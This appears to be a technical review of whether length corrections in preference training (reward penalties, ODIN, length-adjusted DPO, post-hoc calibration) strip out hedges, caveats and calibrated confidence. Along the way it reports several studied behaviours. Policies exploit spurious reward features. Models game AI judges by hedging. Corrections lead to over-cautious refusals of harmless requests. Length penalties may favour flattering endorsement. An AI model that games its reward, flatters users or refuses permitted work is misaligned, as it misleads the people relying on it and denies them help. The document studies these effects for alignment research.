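# Does correcting length bias in preference training erode hedging and calibration?

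## Length bias, its corrections, and what hedging and calibration mean

Developers usually finish a language model with preference training. People or other AI models compare pairs of answers, and the model is trained to produce the kind of answer that wins. A well-documented side effect is that models write longer answers, and much of the extra length adds nothing for the reader. Developers respond with length corrections, which reduce the advantage of long answers in training or cancel it in evaluation. But hedges such as "probably", exceptions to general rules and corrections of the user's mistakes also take words, so a length correction might remove them along with the padding. It might also damage calibration, the match between the confidence expressed in a model's answers and how often those answers are right.

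Suppose a user asks, "After Einstein failed mathematics at school, how old was he when he learned calculus?" The question has a false premise, since Einstein did well in mathematics. It is also unknown exactly how old he was when he learned calculus, because the evidence consists of recollections from decades later.

A padded answer might read: "Great question! Albert Einstein, one of the most famous physicists of all time, learned calculus at the age of 15, which is a truly remarkable and inspiring achievement."

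A careful answer might read: "He did not fail mathematics; he was good at it. He had probably learned calculus by 15, though that age comes from his own recollection many years later."

Both answers are 28 words long. The padded answer could lose most of its words without losing information. The careful answer contains a premise correction (he did not fail), a hedge ("probably") and a caveat (the date rests on recollection). Removing these would leave only six words, "He had learned calculus by 15." A length correction based only on word count would treat both answers the same.

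### How preference training works

Training starts from a model that can already follow instructions. The model writes two answers to a prompt, and a rater picks the better one. The dataset consists of many thousands of these choices.

Developers use the dataset to train a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score. The usual recipe is the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, dating from 1952. It assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

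$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the careful answer scores one point more than the padded one, it has a 73% chance of winning. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded picks as likely as possible, which means minimising $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over all pairs, with $y_w$ the winner and $y_l$ the loser. This loss does not account for why an answer won, so the scores come to reflect any feature that tends to separate winners from losers, and length is among the easiest to detect.

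The next step trains the language model itself, which the literature calls the policy, to produce answers with high scores. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The second term, the KL divergence, measures how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved from those of the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The exact solution is known:

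$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

So training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. When $\beta$ is small, a small error in the reward can cause a large change in behaviour. Algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) move the policy towards this solution step by step. Best-of-N selection uses the same scores without training the policy. It samples N answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score.

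Direct preference optimization (DPO), from 2023, skips the separate reward model. Turning the solution above around expresses the reward through the policy: up to a constant for each prompt, $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$. The constant cancels when two answers to the same prompt meet, so this expression can go straight into the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

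The policy then learns directly from the recorded comparisons. Training raises the probability of the preferred responses relative to the rejected ones, so the policy also picks up any bias the raters had.

### Where length bias comes from

Raters lean slightly towards longer answers. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how often always picking the longer answer would match the recorded preference. Guessing would match 50% of the time. Picking the longer answer matched 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, where people judged long answers to open questions, 59.6% on Stack, which uses votes from the StackExchange technical forums, and 63.1% on RLCD, a set of dialogues with machine-made preferences. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found that the longer answer was preferred in 58% of pairs in a dialogue dataset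 from Anthropic.

Some of this preference for longer answers is justified, since a fuller answer is often more helpful. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) survey the research in *Reward Bias Substitution* and conclude that part of the link between length and reward reflects real information. The careful answer about Einstein is an example.

Reward models then turn a slight preference for longer answers into a strong one. Singhal and colleagues scored sets of eight answers to the same prompt and found correlations between length and reward of 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. They traced the cause to a minority of easy examples. On most pairs, the reward model never learned to confidently tell the preferred answer from the rejected one. Where it was confident, whether right or wrong, it mostly favored the longer answer. In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) later trained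 an ordinary reward model on human-ranked conversations and split its test results by length. It identified the preferred answer 86.8% of the time when that answer was longer, but only 39.3% of the time, worse than guessing, when it was shorter.

Optimising the policy amplifies the bias again. Singhal and colleagues found that PPO increased the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens (words or parts of words) on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. They also sorted answers into groups of similar length and measured how much reward rose within each group. These within-group gains made up only 2% of the total reward gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The rest came from moving to longer answers.

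They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, AI judges preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary PPO. On RLCD, the figures were 64% and 63%. The judges' preference for longer answers does not fully explain these results, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave even longer text on both datasets but won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD. Training for length under a KL term apparently made answers more descriptive as well as longer, so length and substance were hard to separate even with a length-only reward.

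DPO shows the same pattern without a reward model. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) used two human-rated datasets in which the preferred responses were only slightly longer than the rejected ones (79.6 vs. 75.7 tokens in dialogue, 37.9 vs. 35.2 in summaries). The DPO models wrote responses about twice as long on average, well outside the range of the training data.

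### How large the bias is today

Those results date from 2023 and early 2024, and reward models have changed since. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) compared an older reward model, based on the DeBERTa language model, with four newer ones at or near the top of the public rankings. Each reward model had to choose between a correct and a wrong answer to school mathematics problems. In one condition, the correct answer was concise, at 171 words on average, and in the other, a language model had lengthened it to 477 words without changing the result. An unbiased reward model should pick the correct answer equally often in both conditions.

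The DeBERTa model did no better than chance on the concise answers and chose the stretched ones at a high rate, which is the classic length bias. Several of the newer models erred in the opposite direction and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Fein and colleagues link this to training data that the developers had curated to remove the bias toward long answers. This is overcorrection, where the length correction is so strong that shorter answers win even when they are worse.

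On ordinary prompts, the newer models look closer to neutral about length. Lamparth and colleagues generated 64 answers to each prompt in AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, and correlated score with length among answers to the same prompt. The correlation was 0.17 for the DeBERTa model, between 0.07 and 0.13 for three newer models from the Skywork family, and −0.06 for a newer model from the Allen Institute. The 2023 correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 also compare answers to the same prompt, so the drop is large, although the prompts and the answering models differ.

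Pooling answers to different prompts gives a much higher average, 0.316 across the five models, but that figure partly reflects prompts that draw both longer answers and higher scores. Training and best-of-N selection only choose between answers to the same prompt, so the lower figures are the relevant ones.

Zhao and colleagues fitted a small neural network to the relation between length and reward. Reward rose steeply with length among short answers, then levelled off, and in some cases fell for very long ones. Short answers are also where a few added words are most likely to be a premise correction or a caveat, so the extra reward for length in that range may partly be a reward for content.

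### The main corrections

The simplest correction charges for every token. Lamparth and colleagues write it as

$$\tilde{R}(x,y) = R_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n_{\mathrm{tok}}(y)}{100}$$

where $R_{\mathrm{RM}}$ is the reward model's score, $n_{\mathrm{tok}}$ the number of tokens and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. Take $\lambda = 8$, the strongest setting they used, and count each word as one token. The padded and the careful answer each lose 2.24 points and the bare answer loses 0.48. The careful answer therefore has to beat the bare one by more than 1.76 points on the reward model's own scale to stay ahead. Of that sum, "probably" accounts for 0.08, the premise correction for 0.80 and the caveat for 0.88. A per-token penalty presses lightly on one-word hedges and about ten times harder on the clauses that explain them.

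Early length penalties were hard to use. Singhal and colleagues based the size of the penalty on the spread of rewards in each batch, and on two of their three datasets training then failed to raise the reward. On the third, RLCD, answers fell from 94 to 72 tokens, but AI judges preferred the penalised policy to ordinary PPO only 44% of the time.

For DPO, Park and colleagues start from the same idea. They subtract $\alpha|y|$ from the reward in the training objective, where $|y|$ is the length of the answer in tokens, and solve for the best policy as before:

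$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{(r(x,y)-\alpha|y|)/\beta}$$

Expressing the reward through the policy now leaves an extra $\alpha|y|$, and the loss becomes

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} + \alpha|y_w| - \alpha|y_l|\right)$$

In effect, the length term makes the model learn less from a comparison when the rater chose the longer answer, whatever the reason for the choice, and more when the rater chose the shorter one. With $\alpha = 0.01$, which they used for dialogue, a pair whose winner is 100 tokens longer has a weight of 0.27 at the start of training, and a pair whose winner is 100 tokens shorter has a weight of 0.73. Without the term, both would have a weight of 0.5.

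The term brought average lengths back near those of the starting model. Researchers disagree about whether quality held. Park and colleagues report win rates up to about 20% higher than those of ordinary DPO models with the same average length, but those models used a different $\beta$. Lamparth and colleagues point out that at one fixed $\beta$, the win rate on the summaries fell from about 0.56 to 0.45. They calculate that this drop is statistically significant, although Park and colleagues say it is not.

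*ODIN* moves the correction into the reward model. Chen and colleagues give the model two outputs, or heads: a quality score $r^Q$ and a length score $r^L$. The two are trained together so that their sum predicts the raters' choices in the usual Bradley-Terry way. A further loss pushes length into one head and out of the other:

$$\mathcal{L}_L = \big|\rho(r^Q, L)\big| - \rho(r^L, L)$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch and $L$ is the answer's length. Another term keeps the weights of the two heads orthogonal, so that they draw on different features. Developers then discard the length head and train the policy on $r^Q$ alone. On held-out comparisons, the reward's correlation with length fell from 0.451 to −0.03, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Accuracy on pairs where the shorter answer was preferred rose from 39.3% to 45.4%, which is still below chance, so some bias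 remained even after the correlation was removed.

Post-hoc calibration leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores afterwards. (Despite the name, it has nothing to do with calibrated confidence.) Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, subtract from each score the average score of answers of similar length:

$$\hat{r}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x',y') \;:\; \big||y'|-|y|\big| < d\,\big]$$

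The distance $d$ determines what counts as similar. Their preferred version replaces the plain average with a smooth curve fitted to the data, so it can capture nonlinear bias. It needs no retraining and processes 300,000 scored answers in about 30 seconds on one processor.

The method assumes that, on average, true quality does not depend on length. If 28-word answers really are better than six-word ones because more of them correct false premises, the subtraction removes that advantage along with the bias. An answer still keeps any advantage it has over others of the same length.

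The adjustment can also overshoot. When Lamparth and colleagues applied it to their five reward models, the pooled correlation with length fell from 0.316 to 0.037, as intended. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the five models now tended to score longer answers lower, and the average absolute correlation with length rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116.

Fein and colleagues instead correct for length inside the reward model. They average the model's internal activations for lengthened answers and for concise ones, take the difference as a "length direction", and remove that component from the activations before the model computes its score. Across the same five models, this lowered the average same-prompt correlation from 0.10 to 0.04.

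The per-token penalty, the length term in DPO and post-hoc calibration depend only on length. The padded and careful answers are equally long, so these corrections don't change how the original preferences ranked them against each other. Whether hedges survive depends on how the reward model scores careful text against padding of the same length, and on whether the careful answer's lead over the bare one exceeds the correction for its 22 extra words. *ODIN* and removing the length direction change the scores themselves, so they can reorder even answers of equal length, for better or worse. Some newer penalties vary with the prompt or the content. Evaluations have their own correction, the length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often a model would win if answers were equally long.

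### Hedges, caveats, stated confidence and abstention

Arguments about lost "uncertainty" often run together four things that a length correction can affect differently.

| | In the Einstein example | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | "probably" | Count such phrases, or add one to an answer and see how its score changes |
| Caveat | "that date rests on his own recollection" | Check whether the answer contains the limit or exception |
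| Stated confidence | "By 15. Confidence: 70%" | Ask for a probability and compare it with how often the answers are right |
| Abstention | "I don't know" | Count the questions left unanswered |

A hedge expresses how sure the speaker is, while a caveat states a fact about the world, such as an exception. "This drug is safe at normal doses, except for people with liver disease" contains a caveat but expresses no doubt. A model can also be certain when it corrects a false premise, such as the belief that Einstein failed mathematics. Counting words like "probably" is therefore a poor way to check whether answers still contain the exceptions and corrections a reader needs.

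Models usually state a confidence level only when a researcher asks for one in a calibration test, so readers of an ordinary conversation have to judge confidence from the wording. Fein and colleagues test reward models on wording and stated confidence separately. One experiment puts "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of an answer, and another appends a confidence level of low, medium or high. Lamparth and colleagues likewise warn against treating an assertive tone and a stated number as the same quantity.

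Abstention differs from hedging because it is short. "I don't know" takes three words, so a per-token penalty favors it over an explanation of what is uncertain. A model could therefore start to decline more questions while qualifying fewer of its answers. A test that counts only hedges would miss the rise in abstention, and Lamparth and colleagues note that they did not measure abstention.

### Two measures of calibration

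Suppose a model answers ten questions and gives a confidence level with each answer. It gets four of the five answers with 90% confidence right, and two of the five with 60% confidence.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into groups by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{accuracy}_b - \mathrm{confidence}_b\big|$$

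The 90% group was right 80% of the time, a gap of 0.10. The 60% group was right 40% of the time, a gap of 0.20. Each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.15, where 0 would be perfect.

AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer had higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two tied in 10, and the wrong answer had higher confidence in 2. The AUROC is therefore (12 + 5) / 24, or 0.71, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

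Lamparth and colleagues compute both measures on 1,000 trivia questions, asking the policy for an answer and a probability and sorting the results into ten groups of equal width. Neither measure takes any account of hedges in the text. To see what follows from that, suppose the model had written "probably" in its five less certain answers, and then change one thing at a time:

| Change to the ten answers | Answers with a hedge | ECE | AUROC |
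|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| Hedges disappear, stated numbers stay | 0 | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| Hedges stay, model states 95% every time | 5 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Model states 60% every time | 5 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| One more wrong answer in each group, numbers stay | 5 | 0.35 | 0.71 |

A model can lose every hedge and keep its calibration, as the second row shows, but its readers would still be worse off because most of them never ask for a number. The third row shows the reverse, where the prose hedges as much as before but the model's stated confidence has become useless. In the fourth row, ECE is perfect even though the stated confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, which is why researchers also report AUROC. In the last row, ECE more than doubles because the model gets more questions wrong, with no rise in confidence. A higher ECE after a length penalty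 could therefore reflect higher confidence, lower accuracy or both, and researchers need separate figures for confidence and accuracy to tell which.

### The answers on offer

Researchers and developers disagree about whether length correction erodes hedging and calibration. Some think it does. Lamparth and colleagues write that "penalizing length discourages hedging", and on this view training then drifts towards confident-sounding answers. Others think it does not, because the correction mostly removes padding and a shorter answer can still include the caveats it needs. A third view is that the effect depends on the correction, since a fixed penalty per token penalizes a caveat as much as a compliment of the same length, while a method that takes account of the question or the content does not have to.

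## The case that correcting for length removes hedging

Length correction may erode hedging because hedging takes words, and a length penalty lowers the reward equally for every word, whatever the word contributes. Reward models also tend to score doubtful phrases below confident ones. Hedges therefore earn less reward per word than most other parts of an answer, so a policy that has to shorten its answers gains most by dropping them. Lamparth and colleagues argue along these lines.

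### Hedges take words

The link between hedging and length has some support. Lamparth and colleagues cite Zhang, Das and Zhang (2025), who found that language models can write longer answers when they are unsure, because they hedge, qualify and elaborate more. The reward in *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to caption images, also reflects this link. It penalises hedging directly, but allows one to three hedges in a typical caption of 150 to 300 words because a long caption has room for more.

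Some of this hedging is of little use. Zhang and colleagues found that the long, unsure answers were also worse than concise ones. The penalty in *ClaimDiff-RL* exists because a model can game its judge by hedging most of its claims. A drop in hedging is therefore a loss only if some of the removed hedges were informative.

### What a caveat costs

Under the per-token penalty, adding a 15-token caveat lowers the reward by 0.6 points at λ = 4 and 1.2 points at λ = 8, the two strengths that Lamparth and colleagues tested. The effect on behaviour depends on β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. As a hypothetical example, suppose β is 1, the starting model adds the caveat half the time, and the reward model gives the same score with or without it. The optimal policy then adds the caveat 35% of the time at λ = 4 and 23% of the time at λ = 8.

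Padding of the same length would become rarer by the same amount. Showing that hedges fare worse than padding requires considering how the reward model scores them. In the next example, also invented, the reward model's length bias adds 0.03 points per token, and the model deducts 0.3 points for a phrase that expresses doubt. An exact length correction removes the 0.03 points per token, which is the same as a penalty with λ = 3.

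| Words added to an answer (invented values) | Tokens | No correction | Exact correction | Penalty with λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 15 | +0.45 | 0 | −0.75 |
| Caveat that expresses doubt | 15 | +0.15 | −0.30 | −1.05 |
| "Probably" | 1 | −0.27 | −0.30 | −0.35 |
| Exception whose content earns 0.5 points | 15 | +0.95 | +0.50 | −0.25 |

Without a correction, the doubtful caveat gains 0.45 points for its length and loses 0.30 for expressing doubt, so training encourages it. The exact correction removes the gain from length. Padding is no longer rewarded, as the correction's designers intended, but the caveat is left with a score of −0.30, so training discourages it even though the correction is no stronger than it should be.

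The change of sign depends on the deduction for doubt. Without it, the caveat would fall from +0.45 to 0, just like the padding. More generally, let a caveat have $n$ tokens, let $\ell$ be the length bias per token, and let the reward model add $v$ for the caveat's information and deduct $h$ for its doubt. The caveat is worth $\ell n + v - h$ before an exact correction and $v - h$ after it. Training switches from encouraging the caveat to discouraging it only if

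$$v < h < v + \ell n$$

This argument therefore needs separate evidence that reward models lower an answer's score more for expressing doubt than they raise it for the information that comes with the doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) and Fein and colleagues both report that reward models give hedged answers lower scores, but the size of the effect at equal length is a separate question.

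The example also shows that the correction mostly affects long hedges. Uncorrected training already discourages short ones like "probably", because one token of length bias hardly offsets the deduction. A hedge breaks even at 10 tokens, and uncorrected training encourages longer ones.

Reward models may not penalize a caveat that states a plain fact. If they penalize only expressions of doubt, an exact length correction should not remove factual exceptions or corrections of false premises, as long as the reward model rewards their content.

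A length penalty stronger than the bias can still remove useful qualifications. In the last row of the table, the exact correction keeps the useful exception but λ = 8 removes it, regardless of how the reward model scores expressions of doubt. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) describes a similar effect in models trained to reason through problems. Early in training under a length penalty, shorter responses were more often correct than longer ones. That advantage shrank as training went on, which the paper interprets as a shift from cutting redundant reasoning to thinking too little. A larger λ shortened responses faster but reduced accuracy more for the same reduction in length.

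Real length bias is also not a constant 0.03 points per token. The reward curve that Zhao and colleagues fitted levels off at roughly 100 tokens, so length bias may add nothing to the reward for a caveat near the end of a long answer. A constant penalty of 0.03 points per token would still subtract 0.45 points for a 15-token caveat there. A penalty that is right on average can therefore be too strong for long answers and too weak for short ones.

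### Bias substitution

Lamparth and colleagues fit this argument into a general theory of what happens when developers remove one bias from a reward. They describe each answer by a set of measurable features, such as its length, its expressed confidence and how far it agrees with the user. On a fixed set of answers, they find the weighted sum of these features that best approximates the reward model's scores. The weight on a feature measures how much the reward relies on it. A single-axis correction reduces one of these weights, and in its standard form it removes the weight completely:

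$$M_i(\tilde{R}) = \tilde{R} - g_i\,\phi_i$$

Here $\tilde{R}$ is the reward model's score, $\phi_i$ is the feature that developers want to neutralise, and $g_i$ is its weight. The correction is a projection. On the answers used to fit it, it reduces the weight on length to zero and leaves every other weight unchanged. In the example above, it removes the 0.03 points per token but keeps the deduction for doubt. The per-token penalty has the same form, except that the developer chooses the weight instead of estimating it.

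Other features of the policy's answers can still change, because they tend to go together with length. The paper demonstrates this with a simplified model in which every feature follows a bell curve. The reward is $a$ times length, plus $b$ times a second feature, plus a term for real quality. In the starting model's answers, length and the second feature have a correlation of $\rho$. Training shifts the average of the second feature by $(\rho a + b)/\beta$ if the reward includes length, and by $b/\beta$ if a correction has removed it. The correction therefore changes the second feature by

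$$\Delta_2 = -\frac{\rho\, a}{\beta}$$

The reward model's weight on the second feature, $b$, has cancelled out. Suppose that feature is the amount of hedging, with $a = 1$, $\beta = 1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, so that longer answers tend to contain more hedging. If hedging lowers the reward, with $b = -0.3$, correcting for length moves hedging from 0.2 above the starting model's level to 0.3 below it. If hedging raises the reward, with $b = 0.3$, the correction moves it from 0.8 above that level to 0.3 above, which is the same drop of 0.5.

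If longer answers contain more hedging, a length-corrected policy will hedge less than an uncorrected one, however the reward model scores hedging. It will hedge less than the model that training started from only if the reward model penalizes hedging. In the first case, the correction may only remove the extra hedging that came with extra length, which is hard to call erosion. A study of the question therefore needs to compare the corrected policy with the starting model as well as with the uncorrected policy.

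Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by comparing the policy trained on the corrected reward with one trained on the original. They check whether true quality rose or fell, and whether any spurious feature other than the one being corrected changed. A feature is spurious if changing it doesn't affect true quality when the prompt and the other features are held fixed.

| Change in true quality | No other spurious feature moves | Another spurious feature moves |
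|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Bias substitution (neutral) |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Bias substitution (harmful) |

Where lost hedging belongs in this table depends on whether the hedging was useful. The paper treats stated confidence as spurious with respect to factual accuracy, so higher confidence combined with lower accuracy counts as harmful substitution. But useful caveats are part of an answer's quality, so a correction that removed them without changing any spurious feature would be overcorrection.

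Overcorrection in this sense has two possible causes. The correction may be too strong, in which case a weaker version would improve on the original reward. Or length may carry real information, for instance because the longer answers are the ones with caveats, in which case no strength of correction helps. Lamparth and colleagues propose distinguishing the two by applying the correction at several partial strengths and checking whether true quality ever rises above its uncorrected level. Published work rarely includes this test.

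### Why the usual checks can miss it

Developers often check a correction on a fixed set of answers, for example by testing whether the corrected reward model still picks the better answer in each pair. Training then produces new answers, and length, confidence and quality may be related differently in those. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score based only on the fixed set can always distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in the set.

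The proof constructs four situations with the same reward model, the same correction and the same fixed set of answers. The reward is the sum of length, a second spurious feature and true quality, and the correction removes length. Every possible check on the fixed set gives the same result in all four. Only the starting model differs, in how the length of its answers correlates with the other two features. With β = 1, each change caused by the correction is just the corresponding correlation with its sign reversed:

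| Correlation of length with the other spurious feature | Correlation of length with quality | Change in the other spurious feature | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Shortening a model's answers will improve them if its long answers are mostly padding, but will make them worse if its long answers are the careful ones. Developers can't tell which is true of their own model from answers produced by another source.

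The result has an exception when the fixed set comes from the starting model itself and β is known. A developer can then reweight those answers to estimate what the trained policy will do, but the estimate becomes unreliable when training favors answers that the starting model rarely gives.

Ordinary checks are still useful despite the proof. Lamparth and colleagues cite Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), who trained ten reward models of varying quality and optimised a policy against each. The rank correlation between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and its policy's performance was 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.61 for PPO. Benchmark accuracy is therefore a fair guide to the average result, but it can still fail to predict the effect of a particular correction.

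Checks based on rankings also miss changes in scale. If a correction halves all differences in reward, the reward model still ranks every pair in the same order. But this has the same effect on training as doubling β, so the policy moves less. Some of the change in hedging after a correction could come from this weaker training.

A second theorem shows that a checker can always identify the outcome if they also have answers from the policies trained with and without the correction and know which features are spurious. The proof is short because these averages define the outcomes. In practice, nobody has a complete list of spurious features or a perfect measure of quality, so a developer can only rule out substitution among the features they measured.

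A test that tracks only average confidence can also miss a loss of calibration. If a policy becomes more confident when it is wrong and less confident when it is right, its average confidence could stay the same while its AUROC falls sharply.

The theorems do not show how often substitution happens. One of the four situations in the proof is a clean success, and the proof does not show that it is less likely than the others. In the simplified model, however, a clean success requires a correlation of exactly zero between length and the other spurious feature, so some change in reliance on that feature is almost inevitable. Whether the change is large enough to matter is an empirical question.

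They also do not predict which feature will change. In the paper's own training run, stated confidence rose under a length penalty. But the paper also cites Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who tried the length penalty of Singhal and colleagues on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The win rate still declined late in training, and the remaining fault was over-cautious refusals, which are nearly the opposite of overconfidence. Miao and colleagues showed these refusals only through examples and did not measure them against the unpenalised policy. The refusals are consistent with the incentive a length penalty creates, since a refusal can be very short and so lose little reward.

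A length penalty could also encourage flattery by favouring endorsement over criticism. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit users who had described a personal conflict and whom other users had judged to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, after controlling for the model and the post. However, when the models gave a separate verdict on who was at fault, that verdict was not reliably linked to the answer's length.

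### The survey of 30 corrections

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training to find out whether existing research would have detected substitution. About half target length, including *ODIN*, post-hoc calibration and the length term in DPO. None of the 30 measured confidence in the trained policy's answers. Lamparth and colleagues list only three works as tracking any feature of those answers besides the one being corrected. All three tracked length, and one also tracked refusals.

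Lamparth and colleagues classify five of the works as showing a fall in true quality in at least one setting, but the evidence is mixed. For two of the five, the evidence comes from Lamparth and colleagues' own tests. One of those two is the method of Fein and colleagues, which improved the selected answers for four of five reward models and worsened them for one. None of the five works includes the measurements needed to tell overcorrection from substitution.

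Twelve others tested the trained policy and found an improvement. Zhao and colleagues, for example, report higher length-controlled win rates and shorter answers in all seven settings. The remaining thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on the policy's quality.

The studies report no figures on confidence, so they do not show whether these corrections reduced hedging. The survey does weaken one possible reply to the case, that so many successful corrections would have revealed the problem by now. Most of the reported gains are win rates from AI judges, and if those judges also prefer confident answers, a policy could win more often because it had dropped its hedges.

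It is also unsurprising that no work met the survey's standard for proven success, because Lamparth and colleagues introduced the standard in that same paper and it requires measuring several untargeted features in the trained policy. Failing to meet it is weak evidence that a correction did harm.

The closest any of the 30 came to measuring caution was counting refusals. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on examples designed to teach it what makes an answer good, then used it for best-of-N selection. Refusals of harmless requests were 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more common among the selected answers than among those chosen by an uncorrected reward model. This is a small move towards caution, but the method does not target length specifically, and refusing a request is different from hedging an answer. A direct test would need little extra work, since anyone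 who develops a correction already has both versions of the reward and could compare hedges and stated confidence in the answers each produces.

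## The case that shorter answers lose padding and little else

Defenders of length correction can concede that it removes some hedges and still argue that readers lose little. The loss is small, and readers may even end up better informed, if long answers mislead people, much of the extra length comes from models lacking the answer, and most hedges are poor guides to error. The evidence comes from research on how people read AI answers, when models become wordy, and what hedges mean. None of these studies trained a model under a length penalty, so they help to judge the usefulness of words that a correction might delete, but they cannot show which words it would delete.

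### Longer answers raise trust without improving judgment

Readers trust a longer answer more, even when the extra text does not help them judge whether it is right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this with 301 native English speakers in the United States in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, January 2025). Each participant read a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated how likely each was to be right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

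In the first experiment, 122 participants saw the models' ordinary explanations. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The participants' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60, a little better than guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, their main mistake was to trust the models too much.

The second experiment, with the other 179 participants, varied length and confidence separately. Each answer expressed one of three levels of confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") and came with a long explanation, a short one or none. Long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. Answers without an explanation had a median of nine words, as in "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

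Participants trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than none. The data were 25 times as likely if long and short explanations differed in their effect as if they did not, and more than 100 times as likely for short explanations against none. The extra words made people more confident but did not make them better judges. The AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the data were about four times as likely if there was no real difference between the two.

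The nine-word answers also show that a hedge does not need a long answer. The level of confidence expressed had a strong effect on trust for all three models, and three or four words are enough to express it. A length correction could in principle remove a hundred words of explanation and keep the hedge.

The same experiment shows why it matters whether a length correction keeps the wording that expresses uncertainty. Steyvers and colleagues had spread the three levels of confidence evenly over the questions, so the wording gave no clue to whether an answer was right. They then simulated a model whose wording reflects its internal confidence by keeping only the estimates where the two happened to match. In that subset, participants' estimates were better calibrated than with ordinary explanations, and they separated right answers from wrong ones better for all three models. A correction that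 shortens "I am not sure that the answer is [A]" to "The answer is [A]" would save five words but lose this benefit.

The experiment also measured only one use of an explanation. Most participants lacked the knowledge to check what they read. On the multiple-choice questions, they accepted the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time on the same questions. An expert might find a flaw in a long explanation that wouldn't be visible in a nine-word answer. Participants who rated themselves as more knowledgeable were not significantly better at judging the answers, but a self-rating on exam topics is a weak measure of expertise.

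### Rambling as a sign of not knowing

The link between length and doubt supports the argument that length corrections remove hedges, but it also supports the argument that they remove mostly padding. If a model writes more because it does not know the answer, much of the extra text may be worthless. In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) call this verbosity compensation and compare it to the way people hesitate when they are unsure. They define it as a response that could be shorter without losing meaning, even though the model was told to be concise.

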